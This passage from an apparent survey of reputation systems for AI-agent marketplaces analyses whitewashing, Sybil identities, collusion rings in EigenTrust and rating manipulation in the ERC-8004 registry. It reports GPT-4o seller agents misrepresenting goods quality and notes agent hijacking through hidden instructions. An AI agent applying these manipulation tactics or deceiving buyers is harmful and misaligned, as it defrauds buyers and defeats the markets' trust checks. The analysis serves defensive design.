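Agents that cheated at random earned less than honest agents under four of the five models, so a test using only random cheating would have made those four look sound. Agents using the combined attack earned at least 2.9 times as much as honest agents under every model. The attackers did not need to know which model was in use, because failed tactics only left them with idle accounts.

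The reputation lag attack worked poorly against the beta system and TRAVOS because buyers had found reliable sellers, and preferred them, by the time the attackers returned with new accounts. In the re-entry attack, attackers prevented this by advertising every product, including those they could not supply, so buyers seldom met an honest seller. In another test, sellers offered the same goods through many accounts and earned three to five times as much as honest sellers with one account. They delivered every order, so there were no dishonest sales for ratings to record.

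Some test conditions favoured the trust models, since all buyers reported honestly, everyone could see every report, and Kerr and Cohen did not tune the attacks. Others favoured the attackers, since accounts were free and two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest. The results show that these tactics can defeat the models, but the profits would differ in a real market. Language models can find such weaknesses without a script. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* that sellers run by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, misrepresented the quality of their goods when ratings were the only check.

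### Why cheap identities make newcomers pay

Re-entry was profitable because the trust models gave unknown sellers a chance. A market can remove that chance by treating newcomers badly, but this also harms honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, examined whether a market with free identities can avoid that harm.

In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see each identity's history. With permanent identities, players can sustain almost full cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. With free identities, this punishment fails because the cheat returns as a newcomer. Players could instead agree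 that everyone stops cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" is more stable. Established players may cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway because they will soon be established themselves. A player who cheats and then takes a new name has to go through this again. The market loses a share α/(2 − α) of the gains from full cooperation, where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the loss is about 5.3%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do noticeably better. So as long as new identities are free, a better scoring formula cannot remove the loss from distrusting newcomers.

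The form of the dues affects how much the market loses. When an established player cheats a newcomer, its extra gain offsets part of the newcomer's loss. Restricting newcomers to small deals is less efficient in the model because nobody gains from the trade that doesn't happen. An entry fee avoids this waste if the market passes the money on to other members, but a single fee does not suit both rich and poor players. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do, and nobody can expect to gain more than 10 from taking part. A fee would need to exceed 100 to stop wealthy players from cheating and rejoining, but any fee above 10 would keep poor players out. A market for AI agents has the same problem if well-funded companies and hobbyists both sell there.

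Friedman and Resnick propose issuing each person one pseudonym per marketplace. The issuer checks who the person is, then signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Members can stay anonymous but can't start again under a new pseudonym, so it is safer to trust newcomers. The scheme fails if people lend out their identities. For AI agents, the issuer would have to check the owner's identity rather than the agent's.

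### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

The basic condition treats h and g as fixed, but a good reputation raises both because it brings an agent more business, and with it more money to steal. Gatta and colleagues model this in *Tempting the Agent*. The agent's volume of business, v, depends on its reputation level F and its maturity M, both between 0 and 1. The volume is zero if either is zero, and a higher level attracts more business when the record behind it is longer. In their examples v = √(FM), so an agent with a level of 0.81 and a maturity of 0.25 has a volume of 0.45.

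In each round the agent either works honestly or steals. Honest work earns a fee f per unit of volume, and the agent chooses how much effort to put in. Effort is costly, but it improves feedback and so raises F. Stealing brings in a share θ of the volume, after which the agent pays a re-entry cost κ and continues with a worse reputation. Without a stake (a deposit that the agent forfeits for cheating), the temptation to steal is

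temptation = (θ − f)v − κ + c − d(V₁ − V₂)

Here c is the cost of effort the agent saves by stealing, V₁ is the value of its future business if it stays honest, and V₂ is that value if it steals. The agent steals when the total is positive.

When reputations change slowly, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − d). This is the basic condition with h = fv and g = θv. In the baseline example, the agent can steal 70% of its volume (θ = 0.7) and earns an honest fee of 6% (f = 0.06). If d = 0.95, f/(1 − d) is 1.2, which is above θ, so a better reputation makes the agent more reluctant to steal. If d = 0.9, it falls to 0.6, and a better reputation makes stealing more attractive.

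With d = 0.9, a re-entry cost of 0.05 and new identities that start with F = M = 0.01, the agent should steal once its volume passes about 0.45. At a level of 0.81, it would stay honest with a maturity of 0.16 but steal with a maturity of 0.25. This agent therefore profits most by building trust and then defecting, and a buyer who waits for a longer record makes the theft more likely. With d = 0.95 and the other values unchanged, stealing is never profitable.

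Gatta and colleagues compared agents that must start again under a new identity after a theft with agents that keep their identity and suffer only a lower score. Stealing was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to start again, because an agent that kept its identity also kept its maturity. A market that responds to fraud with a few bad ratings may therefore deter it less than one that forces cheats to start from nothing.

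The model also predicts that an honest agent puts in less effort as its score rises, since further improvement brings in less extra business. Quality may therefore fall while the score is high, even if the agent never steals. In the model, a longer record increases effort. A stake would make theft less profitable but also tends to reduce effort.

All these results come from theory and numerical solutions, without data from a real market. They also assume feedback is accurate. The simple rule for when temptation grows is reliable only if reputations change slowly. When Gatta and colleagues let each round shift the reputation by 10% or 20%, temptation rose with reputation in some situations and fell in others.

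### Can reputation discipline a language-model agent?

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation is the wrong tool for language-model agents. It lists eight conditions that reputation depends on. The rated party must persist, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly, and be unable to get a new identity easily. Others must be able to observe its behaviour and keep a record of it. A bad reputation must hurt the party, and others must learn from what happens to it.

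In their view, language-model agents fail these conditions because of how they are built. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the agent's name. A new prompt can change the agent's character, which may also drift during long conversations. An agent may apologise when told that it has been punished, but its model's weights stay fixed while it works, so the punishment is recorded only in the current conversation or in an external memory that the operator can erase. Anyone who runs an agent can also copy or replace it in seconds.

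Besides model swaps and whitewashing, Hu and colleagues describe other ways to exploit trust. An outsider can imitate a trusted agent's behaviour closely enough to borrow its credibility. In what they call speed washing, an agent completes many small deals within hours and then exploits the resulting record in one large deal.

One reply is that sanctions can work through the agent's owner. An owner who collects the profits and controls the agent's configuration loses future income when buyers leave, regardless of what the agent remembers. Hu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why reputation works for companies, which have no bodies but whose shareholders and employees bear the losses. They accept the reply for services with identifiable operators, but reject it for agents with no owner and for long chains of delegation, where the person held responsible may have little understanding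 or control. They expect both cases to become more common and point to agents on blockchains that already control their own wallets, but do not estimate how many there are.

Even an agent without an owner may respond to incentives. It can read its score and the market's rules before each deal and work out what it would lose by cheating. In the simulation by Lei and colleagues, GPT-4o sellers deceived buyers less when they stood to lose a deposit. The sellers had a memory of earlier rounds, and their models stayed the same throughout the test. The result is evidence against the claim that fixed weights rule out deterrence, although it doesn't show that deterrence would still work if an agent's model or memory changed often.

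Sanctioning the owner works only if the market can link the agent to its owner. Even then, an owner with a strong incentive to be honest may install an update that performs worse, or an attacker may hijack the agent with instructions hidden in text it reads. Buyers then need to know how the current configuration behaves, and the owner's good record is only indirect evidence of that.

Hu and colleagues propose binding each agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. This would expose a swapped model, but honest owners would also lose their record with every improvement and might delay security fixes to keep it. The proposal doesn't specify how large a change must be to count. Hu and colleagues would also monitor agents as they act and stop those that break declared rules, which protects buyers without predicting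 what an agent will do. Their argument is strongest against scores attached to names that anyone can abandon or reuse. Even if reputation predicts quality poorly, it can still deter cheating when a known owner stands to lose future business.

### Decay, deal limits and probation

Giving old evidence less weight helps buyers only after an agent has started to cheat, and it also makes evidence of cheating fade. Under the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9, one theft lowers the score of an agent with a long flawless record from 0.92 to 0.83, and 16 honest deals, which can all be small, bring it back above 0.90. A system can let bad reports fade more slowly than good ones. This makes it less profitable to rebuild trust and cheat again, but it prolongs the damage from an honest mistake or a false complaint.

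Decay is fairly favourable to newcomers because it limits how far ahead established agents can get. With decay, a newcomer scores 0.84 after five good deals, compared with 0.86 without it, and an established agent can't score above 0.92. But decay also makes an early failure lower a newcomer's score more. If the sixth deal goes wrong, the score falls to 0.70 with decay and 0.75 without.

Limits on deal size keep the possible gain from theft below what the agent would lose, but they must cover all of its open deals together. If 50 buyers each entrust $20 to the same agent before any of them can report a problem, it can steal $1,000. Basic Trunits avoids this because a seller can't use the same units of trust to secure two sales at once. In Kerr and Cohen's tests, it was the only model under which value imbalance earned less than honesty. It still failed against re-entry because each new account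 came with some units.

New identities therefore need very low limits, which shut competent newcomers out of large jobs. If an agent starts with a limit of $10 that grows by 10% with each honest deal, it needs 49 deals to qualify for a $1,000 job. A patient cheat also needs 49 deals but earns an honest profit on each, so the wait deters it only if newcomers earn less than established agents. Counting deals is also a poor safeguard when an agent can complete 49 in an afternoon. A minimum period in days would slow the cheat down, but honest newcomers would have to wait just as long.

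Probation imposes that cost openly by making every new identity work for a time at little or no profit. The table applies the basic condition with h = 1 and d = 0.95. The assumptions are that the market excludes a cheat at once and cannot tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer.

| Profitless rounds for a new identity | Largest theft deterred | Share of expected lifetime profit an honest newcomer loses |
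|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 23% |
| 13 | 10.2 | 49% |
| 30 | 15.9 | 79% |

To deter a theft worth ten rounds of honest profit, the market must take about half of what an honest newcomer could expect to earn, and many newcomers would not enter on those terms. If the market can recognise returning owners, the probation can be much shorter, because a cheat could not start again with a clean record.

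Newcomers may also have trouble getting a first rating. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for agent marketplaces based on payment records, leaves a new supplier unrated until at least one buyer with a related payment history has used it. This prevents new identities from getting a score they haven't earned, but an honest supplier has to find its first customers without a rating.

Even a system designed to resist manipulation may leave many members better off starting again with a new identity. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reports that 23% of honest accounts in its simulations would have ranked higher if they had done so. Whether they would switch depends on how hard it is to join. The paper's system combines probation and earned entry with vouching, in which an established member answers for a newcomer's conduct. An honest voucher who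 knows the newcomer can spare it some of the distrust that a stranger would face.

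## How does coordinated false vouching work, and can a scoring rule be immune to it?

In coordinated false vouching, a group of colluding agents gets a little trust from honest agents and then passes it around the group. Many scoring rules count the same trust again each time it goes round. A designer can limit the gain, but a 2005 theorem shows that no useful rule that treats all identities alike can be fully immune.

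### How EigenTrust turns reports into scores

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed EigenTrust in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). They designed it for networks whose members, called peers, download files directly from one another. Some peers handed out fake or corrupted files, and no central operator could expel them.

Each peer i starts from its own experience. It takes the number of good downloads it has had from peer j, subtracts the number of bad ones, and calls the result s_ij. It then sets negative results to zero and divides by the total:

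c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)

Suppose peer P has results of 6 for X, 3 for Y and −3 for Z. P's normalised trust is 2/3 in X, 1/3 in Y and 0 in Z. Dividing by the sum of the positive results makes each peer's trust add up to 1, so an attacker can't give a friend extra weight by reporting a million good downloads. The division also loses information. Z, which cheated P, gets the same zero as a stranger, and a peer whose partners are all mediocre gives them as much trust as it would give excellent ones.

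The next step is to weight each peer's opinions by that peer's own score. This is circular, since the scores depend on one another, so EigenTrust starts with a guess and repeats one calculation until the scores settle:

t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

Here t is the list of scores, which add up to 1. C is the table of c_ij values, with one row for each rater, and C′ is its transpose, with one row for each peer that receives trust. The list p divides a total of 1 among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and gives everyone else zero. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the share of all trust that goes back to the pre-trusted peers in each round. A peer that has no positive experience with anyone passes all its trust to the pre-trusted peers.

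Suppose P is the only pre-trusted peer and trusts X twice as much as Y, X trusts only Y, Y trusts only P, and a = 0.1. If P starts with a score of 1, the first round leaves P with 0.1, X with 0.6 and Y with 0.3. The scores settle at 0.41 for P, 0.25 for X and 0.34 for Y. Y ends up above X because it receives everything that X passes on, in addition to its share from P.

The formula also describes a visitor who wanders through the network. At each step, the visitor usually follows one of the current peer's trust links, choosing stronger links more often, but jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability a. A peer's score is the share of time the visitor spends at that peer.

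### The original tests

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a simulated network with 60 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted peers and a varying number of attackers. Peers picked sources at random, favoring those with higher scores, but 10% of the time they picked one with a score of zero so newcomers could get started. Honest peers sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

In one test of EigenTrust, the attackers sent only bad files and vouched for one another in a closed chain. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. The result was almost the same when the attackers did not coordinate. Kamvar and colleagues credit the pre-trusted peers for this resistance, because without them the chain raised the attackers' scores considerably.

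In a network with 20 attackers and 53 honest peers, the attackers did the most damage by sending good files half of the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. They needed fewer good uploads when they divided the work. Some attackers, whom Kamvar and colleagues call spies, sent only good files, so honest peers had no reason to distrust them. The spies gave all their trust to partners that sent only bad files. Together they needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 bad downloads, whereas attackers who each mixed good and bad files needed more than 1,000.

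The tests assumed that nobody tampered with the calculation itself. In practice a peer can't be trusted to compute its own score, so EigenTrust assigns several other peers to compute it and takes a majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group making up more than 40% of the network could sway those votes.

### What a collusion ring gains

The formula explains both the failure of the closed chain and the success of the spies. Suppose an honest peer has a score of 0.1 and gives 10% of its trust to a collusion ring whose members vouch only for each other. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the honest peer's score fixed and set a = 0.1. In each round, the honest peer sends the ring

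0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

The ring also keeps 90% of the trust it already has, because its members pass it only to one another. If T is the ring's total score, then

T = 0.9T + 0.009, so T = 0.09

A recipient that passes its trust outward and gets none of it back scores only 0.009, while the ring gets ten times as much from the same honest endorsement. The visitor enters both equally often from outside, but it stays in the ring for ten steps on average because it can leave only by jumping to a pre-trusted peer.

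Two identities are enough to inflate a score by false vouching. If the honest peer trusts A, and A and B vouch only for each other, A scores 0.047 and B scores 0.043. With one accomplice, A has multiplied its own score by about five. Adding more members would spread the combined score of 0.09 over more identities without increasing it.

A ring can only multiply trust it receives, so a ring with no honest endorsements and no pre-trusted members scores zero. The closed chain failed in the original tests because its members sent only bad files, so honest peers gave them no trust to circulate. The spies supplied that trust. Complaints couldn't cancel it, because EigenTrust sets negative results to zero. A cheated peer can withdraw its own trust from the cheat but can't reduce the trust a spy has given.

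A higher value of a shortens the visitor's stay in the ring, but it also weakens honest recommendations that pass through several peers. The last column of the table shows how much trust remains after a chain of four links.

| a | Ring's total | Recipient that passes trust outward | Ring's advantage | Trust left after four links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.190 | 0.0095 | 20 times | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.0090 | 10 times | 66% |
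| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.0080 | 5 times | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 2 times | 6% |

The choice of pre-trusted peers matters even more than the choice of *a*. If one of three pre-trusted peers joins the ring, the ring receives a third of the trust that returns to pre-trusted peers in each round. Its total trust T then satisfies T = 0.9T + 0.1/3, so it holds at least a third of all the trust in the network, even if no honest peer has ever endorsed it.

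If a designer tried to avoid this risk by giving every identity an equal share of p, 900 Sybil identities in a network with 100 honest peers would hold at least 90% of the trust. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, but leave open how best to choose them. On the open internet, agents belonging to strangers may have no founders they all trust.

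### Why no symmetric rule is immune

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, so the problem is not specific to EigenTrust's formula. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that an agent's name doesn't affect its score. It is Sybil-proof if no agent can use extra identities to catch up with or overtake an agent that ranked above it.

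In the proof, the attacker copies the whole network. Suppose a market has 100 agents and the attacker ranks 60th. The attacker registers 100 new identities and files reports among them that reproduce every link in the market. If agent 7 vouches for agent 12, then copy 7 vouches for copy 12. The records now contain two networks that differ only in their agents' names. A symmetric rule must give the top agent and its copy the same score, so the attacker now owns an identity that scores as high as the top agent, without having deceived any honest agent.

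A rule that gives everyone the same score escapes the theorem but is useless. Making mass registration expensive doesn't solve the problem, because a stronger version of the theorem, given in the lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), holds even if an attacker can add only one identity. Under every other symmetric rule, some agent in some network gains from a single Sybil identity. The theorem doesn't show that every agent in every network can gain, so a symmetric rule may still work tolerably in a market where identities are expensive and the stakes are low.

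Agents can benefit from lying even without extra identities. Loiseau also states that if a rule is symmetric and an additional endorsement never lowers an agent's rank, some agents can improve their own rank by misreporting how much they trust others.

### Rules that start from a chosen node

The copying attack fails if the rule calculates scores from a particular starting point, such as the buyer asking for the score or a set of pre-trusted peers. The attacker can copy the starting agent's links, but the rule still starts from the original agent. Trust can reach the copied network only through the trust the attacker has earned.

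The theorem therefore does not rule out Sybil-proof rules that use a chosen starting point, but using one does not guarantee that a rule is Sybil-proof. EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers has a chosen starting point, and two colluding identities can still multiply a score by five.

PathRank does better, according to Loiseau. It ranks agents by the length of the shortest path from the starting node, and stronger trust makes a link shorter. New identities that depend on the attacker for their trust are further away than the attacker, so they can't outrank it. The attacker also can't push down an agent that ranks above it, because that agent is closer to the starting node and its shortest path doesn't pass through the attacker.

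PathRank is hard to game partly because it ignores most of the evidence. An agent with one strong endorsement from the buyer's best contact ranks as high as an agent with that endorsement and 50 others. One careless endorsement by someone close to the buyer can also put a cheat near the top. Methods that limit how much trust can flow through the network use more of the evidence but lose some of PathRank's protection against gaming.

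### Why a network can't simply require one identity each

All of these attacks would be much harder if every party could have only one identity. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network cannot enforce this without an authority that vouches for identities. His model favours the defenders because it assumes that every message arrives and nobody can break the cryptography.

Without an authority, the only direct way for two identities to prove that they belong to different parties is to do something together that one party couldn't do alone. A network could require each identity to solve a hard computing puzzle within a time limit, for example, or to store a large amount of data. Douceur proved that such tests have two limits:

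- A party with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members. The test can't be made harder without excluding the weakest members.
- If the network tests identities at different times, a single party can pass as any number of members, because it can reuse the same computer for each puzzle. Storage tests can avoid this if they continue indefinitely, but then they tie up most of each member's storage.

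Members could instead accept anyone for whom enough existing members vouch. Suppose the network requires five members to vouch for each newcomer. An attacker that can pass the entry test five times will have five accepted identities, which can vouch for a sixth, a seventh and as many more as it likes. If the network requires 50 instead, the attacker only has to establish more identities honestly at the start.

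Timing also matters when members share the testing. If 1,000 honest members run their tests at different times and an identity needs only five of them to vouch for it, an attacker with the resources of one ordinary member can establish 200 identities. The attacker passes five members' tests under one identity, then uses the same computer to pass the next five members' tests under another.

Douceur concludes that a network without an authority would need members with nearly equal resources, would have to test them all simultaneously, and would have to require more vouchers for each member than there are faulty members. He considers these conditions unrealistic at scale. The argument doesn't apply to a marketplace whose operator checks each agent's owner, because that operator is an authority. A network may also depend on an authority implicitly. For instance, a system that identifies members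 by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that assign them, and a change in those organisations' practices could remove the system's protection.

Kamvar and colleagues suggested making newcomers solve a puzzle that a computer can't, such as reading distorted text in an image. A market for AI agents can't use this to stop Sybil identities, since its honest members are programs too.

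### When agents report work done for each other

A designer who can't prevent Sybil identities can still try to limit what an attacker gains from them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks in which agents do jobs for each other without payment and prefer to serve those who have contributed. Each agent computes its own scores for the others from reports of who has worked for whom. An attacker's Sybil identities can falsely report working for one another and then claim real work from honest agents.

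Stannat and colleagues measure an attack by the ratio of the work the attacker gets from honest agents to the work it does for them. They call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker gets work without doing any, or if the ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. They call it weakly beneficial if the attacker gains but the ratio stays bounded.

This distinction corrected an earlier result. Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that every rule with three reasonable properties lets an attacker get work without doing any in return. But in their proof, the attacker had already worked for an honest agent to earn its first trust, and they did not count that work. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

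The impossibility returns under an additional condition that many existing rules meet. Suppose an attacker does one job for an honest agent, then creates a Sybil identity that claims to have done a job for the attacker. The honest agent's rule gives this identity a small positive score. The attacker then adds more identities with the same claim. If new identities don't reduce the scores of existing ones, 1,000 identities have 1,000 times the total score of one, though the attacker has done only one real job. If each score is high enough to get its identity served once, the attacker receives 1,000 jobs in return.

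PathRank is also open to this attack. None of the 1,000 identities can outrank the attacker, but each can rank just below it. A rule can therefore be Sybil-proof in Cheng and Friedman's sense and still let an attacker collect as much work as it wants, because their definition restricts only the rank of each identity, not the total work the identities collect.

A scoring rule can limit the gains from false vouching by making identities that depend on the same agent share a fixed amount of trust. Stannat and colleagues require that all the identities endorsed by one agent together score no more than a single one would have, and that scores shrink fast enough along a chain of identities for the total to stay finite. With three further conditions on how trust passes along paths, they prove that no attack can be strongly beneficial in terms of scores. Rules based on random walks usually share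 trust in this way. In the EigenTrust example, the ring's advantage stays at ten times, however many members it has.

This protection also reduces the trust that honest agents receive. If ten suppliers have each done good work for the same customer, they must split the trust that one of them would have received alone.

The guarantee also allows attacks with quite large gains. An attack that yields ten jobs for every job the attacker does counts as only weakly beneficial, since the attacker must keep working to keep gaining. Limiting scores also doesn't necessarily limit the work an attacker can obtain. Under a personalised version of PageRank, Google's rule for ranking web pages, no score can exceed 1, yet an attacker can obtain unlimited work with one Sybil identity and two very strong links, because a slightly higher score than an honest rival's can win job after job. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin,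 Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) also allows Sybil identities some gain, and tries to limit it by making trust decay as it spreads.

### Judging witnesses by their past accuracy

A buyer can also learn which witnesses to believe, instead of trusting the majority as the beta filter does. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) rates each witness by how accurate its earlier reports were.

A TRAVOS buyer asks for reports only when its confidence in its own experience is too low. Confidence is the probability that the supplier's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of its beta score. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 0.58 for a record of 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones and about 0.98 for 80 good and 26 bad, although both records score 0.75. If the required confidence is 0.95, the buyer asks for reports only in the first case. A ring's false reports therefore can't influence a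 buyer that has enough experience of its own with the supplier.

When the buyer does ask, it compares each report with similar past reports from the same witness. Suppose a witness strongly praised some suppliers, and only five of the buyer's 20 later deals with them went well. The buyer would give that witness's next strong praise very little weight. Even if every other witness repeats the praise, the buyer still discounts each one's report based on its own experience.

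Colluders have several answers to this:

- They can tell the truth about everyone except their partners. A witness that files 95 accurate reports and five false ones is 95% accurate overall, and the buyer may never have tested the five. Zhang's camouflage attack used early honesty in this way, and defeated TRAVOS when most buyers were attackers.
- They can use new identities with no past reports to check, as in Zhang's Sybil whitewashing attack.
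- They can turn the method against honest witnesses. A supplier that serves a witness well and then cheats the buyer makes the witness's truthful praise look like a lie. TRAVOS gives less weight to a witness whose praise proves misleading, whether the witness lied or the supplier treated its customers differently.

The method also requires that the buyer and the witness it is checking have dealt with the same suppliers, which may be rare in a large market of strangers.

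A witness that always lies does the least harm, because a buyer who recognises the pattern can reverse its reports. Colluders do more harm when their reports leave the buyer unable to tell praise for a good supplier from praise for a bad one. Wang, Muller and colleagues used information theory to identify the strongest such attacks, so that designers can build systems to withstand them.

Another approach is to pay witnesses for honest reports. Loiseau's slides describe the peer-prediction method, in which the payment depends on how well a witness's report predicts another witness's report. In his example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A customer has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. Suppose the payment is $1 plus the logarithm of the probability that the first report implies for the second. A witness who has had a bad experience, and expects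 the other witness to be honest, earns $0.31 on average by reporting it and $0.24 by praising the product.

But two witnesses who agree to always give praise earn $0.66 each, while two honest ones average $0.37. Loiseau considers such agreements less likely than honest reporting. That may be true of strangers, but members of a collusion ring already have an agreement, and if they can arrange to be compared with each other, the market pays them more for lying. Choosing the other witness at random from a large pool makes this harder, unless Sybil identities fill the pool.

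### Looking for rings in the pattern of ratings

An operator that can see all the reports can search them for collusion. Li, Shen and Sapra, in *Collusion Detection in Reputation Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, treat this as a separate task from scoring because collusion makes the scores unreliable. Warning signs include pairs that rate each other highly and often, groups whose members place most of their trust in each other, and agents praised by their regular partners but criticized by everyone else.

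Colluders can easily evade a search for mutual praise. If A vouches for B, B for C and C for A, no two members have rated each other, but the ring's total in the EigenTrust example is still 0.09. Kamvar and colleagues tested a closed chain of this form. Spies can evade the search just as easily, because their partners don't need to return the praise.

A ring loses more by evading a search for closed groups, because it has to give some of its trust to outsiders. The table continues the EigenTrust example and assumes that none of this trust returns to the ring.

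| Share of trust the ring passes outward | Ring's total | Advantage over a recipient that passes on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.090 | 10 times |
| 10% | 0.047 | 5.3 times |
| 20% | 0.032 | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 0.016 | 1.8 times |

If the operator investigates every group that gives more than 80% of its trust to its own members, a colluding ring can avoid investigation by staying just below that threshold, but doing so lowers its score by almost two-thirds. Investigating such groups can therefore reduce the gain from collusion even if the operator never catches a ring.

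A lower threshold would reduce the gain further but flag more honest groups. Five agents in a rare specialism, such as Icelandic tax law, may send most of their overflow work to one another because nobody else can do it. They will then rate one another often and positively. Suppose one of them has 18 good outcomes and two bad ones, and 15 of the good reports come from the other four specialists. If the operator deletes those 15, the agent's beta score falls from 0.86 to 0.57, not far above a newcomer's 0.50. The deleted reports may have been the best evidence, since repeat customers are usually satisfied with the work and fellow specialists are well placed to judge it.

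Proof of payment doesn't show whether a close group is honest. A ring can pay its own members for work that nobody does, and the money stays with the same owner. At a 1% fee, fifty fake $20 deals cost the ring $10 in total. An operator learns more by inspecting a sample of the work, or by giving group members jobs from outside buyers and checking the results. These checks take time and money, so they suit large deals better than small ones.

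Operators may want to keep their thresholds secret, a practice that Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compares to the early days of cryptography, when designers relied on ad hoc methods whose security they barely understood. He proposes a system that is provably correct under very pessimistic assumptions. Without such a guarantee, an operator has to treat a suspicious pattern as a reason to investigate. How often the suspicion is right depends on how common rings are, which researchers have begun to measure in a live agent registry.

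## How much false vouching is there in a live agent registry?

In ERC-8004, a public registry standard for AI agents that launched in January 2026, almost no rating comes with evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) traced where reviewers got their money and found that between 41% and 96% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came from reviewers who appeared to be working in groups. Nobody knows how many of these ratings are false, because a live registry has no ground truth and reviewers can share a source of money for innocent reasons.

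### Who can register and who can rate

ERC-8004 is a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token. Whoever holds the token owns the agent and can link it to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. Owners can transfer tokens, so they can sell an identity together with its ratings.
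- The reputation registry stores ratings of agents.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains they studied.

Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register an agent. The rules on who can rate an agent became looser with each version. In the first draft, only registered agents could rate, and only after the rated agent had authorised them. A later draft from Ethereum let anyone rate, but still required the agent's signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that went live removed both the authorisation requirement and the score limit. It rejects ratings from an agent's owner and operators, but an owner can avoid this rule by rating from a new address.

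Authorisation would have kept strangers from slandering an agent but done little to stop false praise, because dishonest owners can authorise their own fake customers. According to the later draft, Sybil attacks would still be possible.

The standard leaves scoring and the detection of fake reviewers to other developers, and De Rossi and colleagues expected them to build scoring services on top of the public records. The standard's contract can return a plain average of an agent's ratings, but the caller must first choose which reviewers to count. According to the specification, unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, so the raw average was never meant as a trust signal. Xiong and colleagues asked whether the records could already serve as one, and what problems scoring services would have to overcome.

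### Many identities, few services

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026. They also collected the files linked to these records, the transaction fees, and payments made through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay one another in a digital dollar called USDC.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
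| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

The count included any service declared in an agent's file, whether or not the service responded, so the share of working agents may be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of identities had no link to a file. On Base, reviewers rated 11,800 agents that had no link, so buyers couldn't find out from the registry what those agents did.

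Some empty or bulk registrations have ordinary explanations. For example, the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

Two other studies of Ethereum found similarly little activity. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents and found that 67 listed a service and 628 had ratings. One reviewer had written 66% of the ratings. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David), a forum study with data to 9 June 2026, found that about 95% of agents had never been reviewed and that agents rarely rated one another. A forum reply pointed out that agents may evaluate each other without recording it on the blockchain, so missing ratings don't prove that they have no dealings.

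The gap between identities and owners was especially large on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which had 88 agents per owner according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz. On 31 January 2026, Wiz found the site's database open to anyone on the internet. Anyone could register unlimited agents in an automated loop, and people could post while posing as agents. The exposed keys would also have let an outsider take over any agent along with its reputation score, called karma. Wiz could count the owners only because of the security flaw, which Moltbook fixed within hours, so the figure reflects a single weekend.

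### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it. The ratings must be comparable, a few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the average arbitrarily, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than the manipulator gains. They found that the raw average met none of these conditions.

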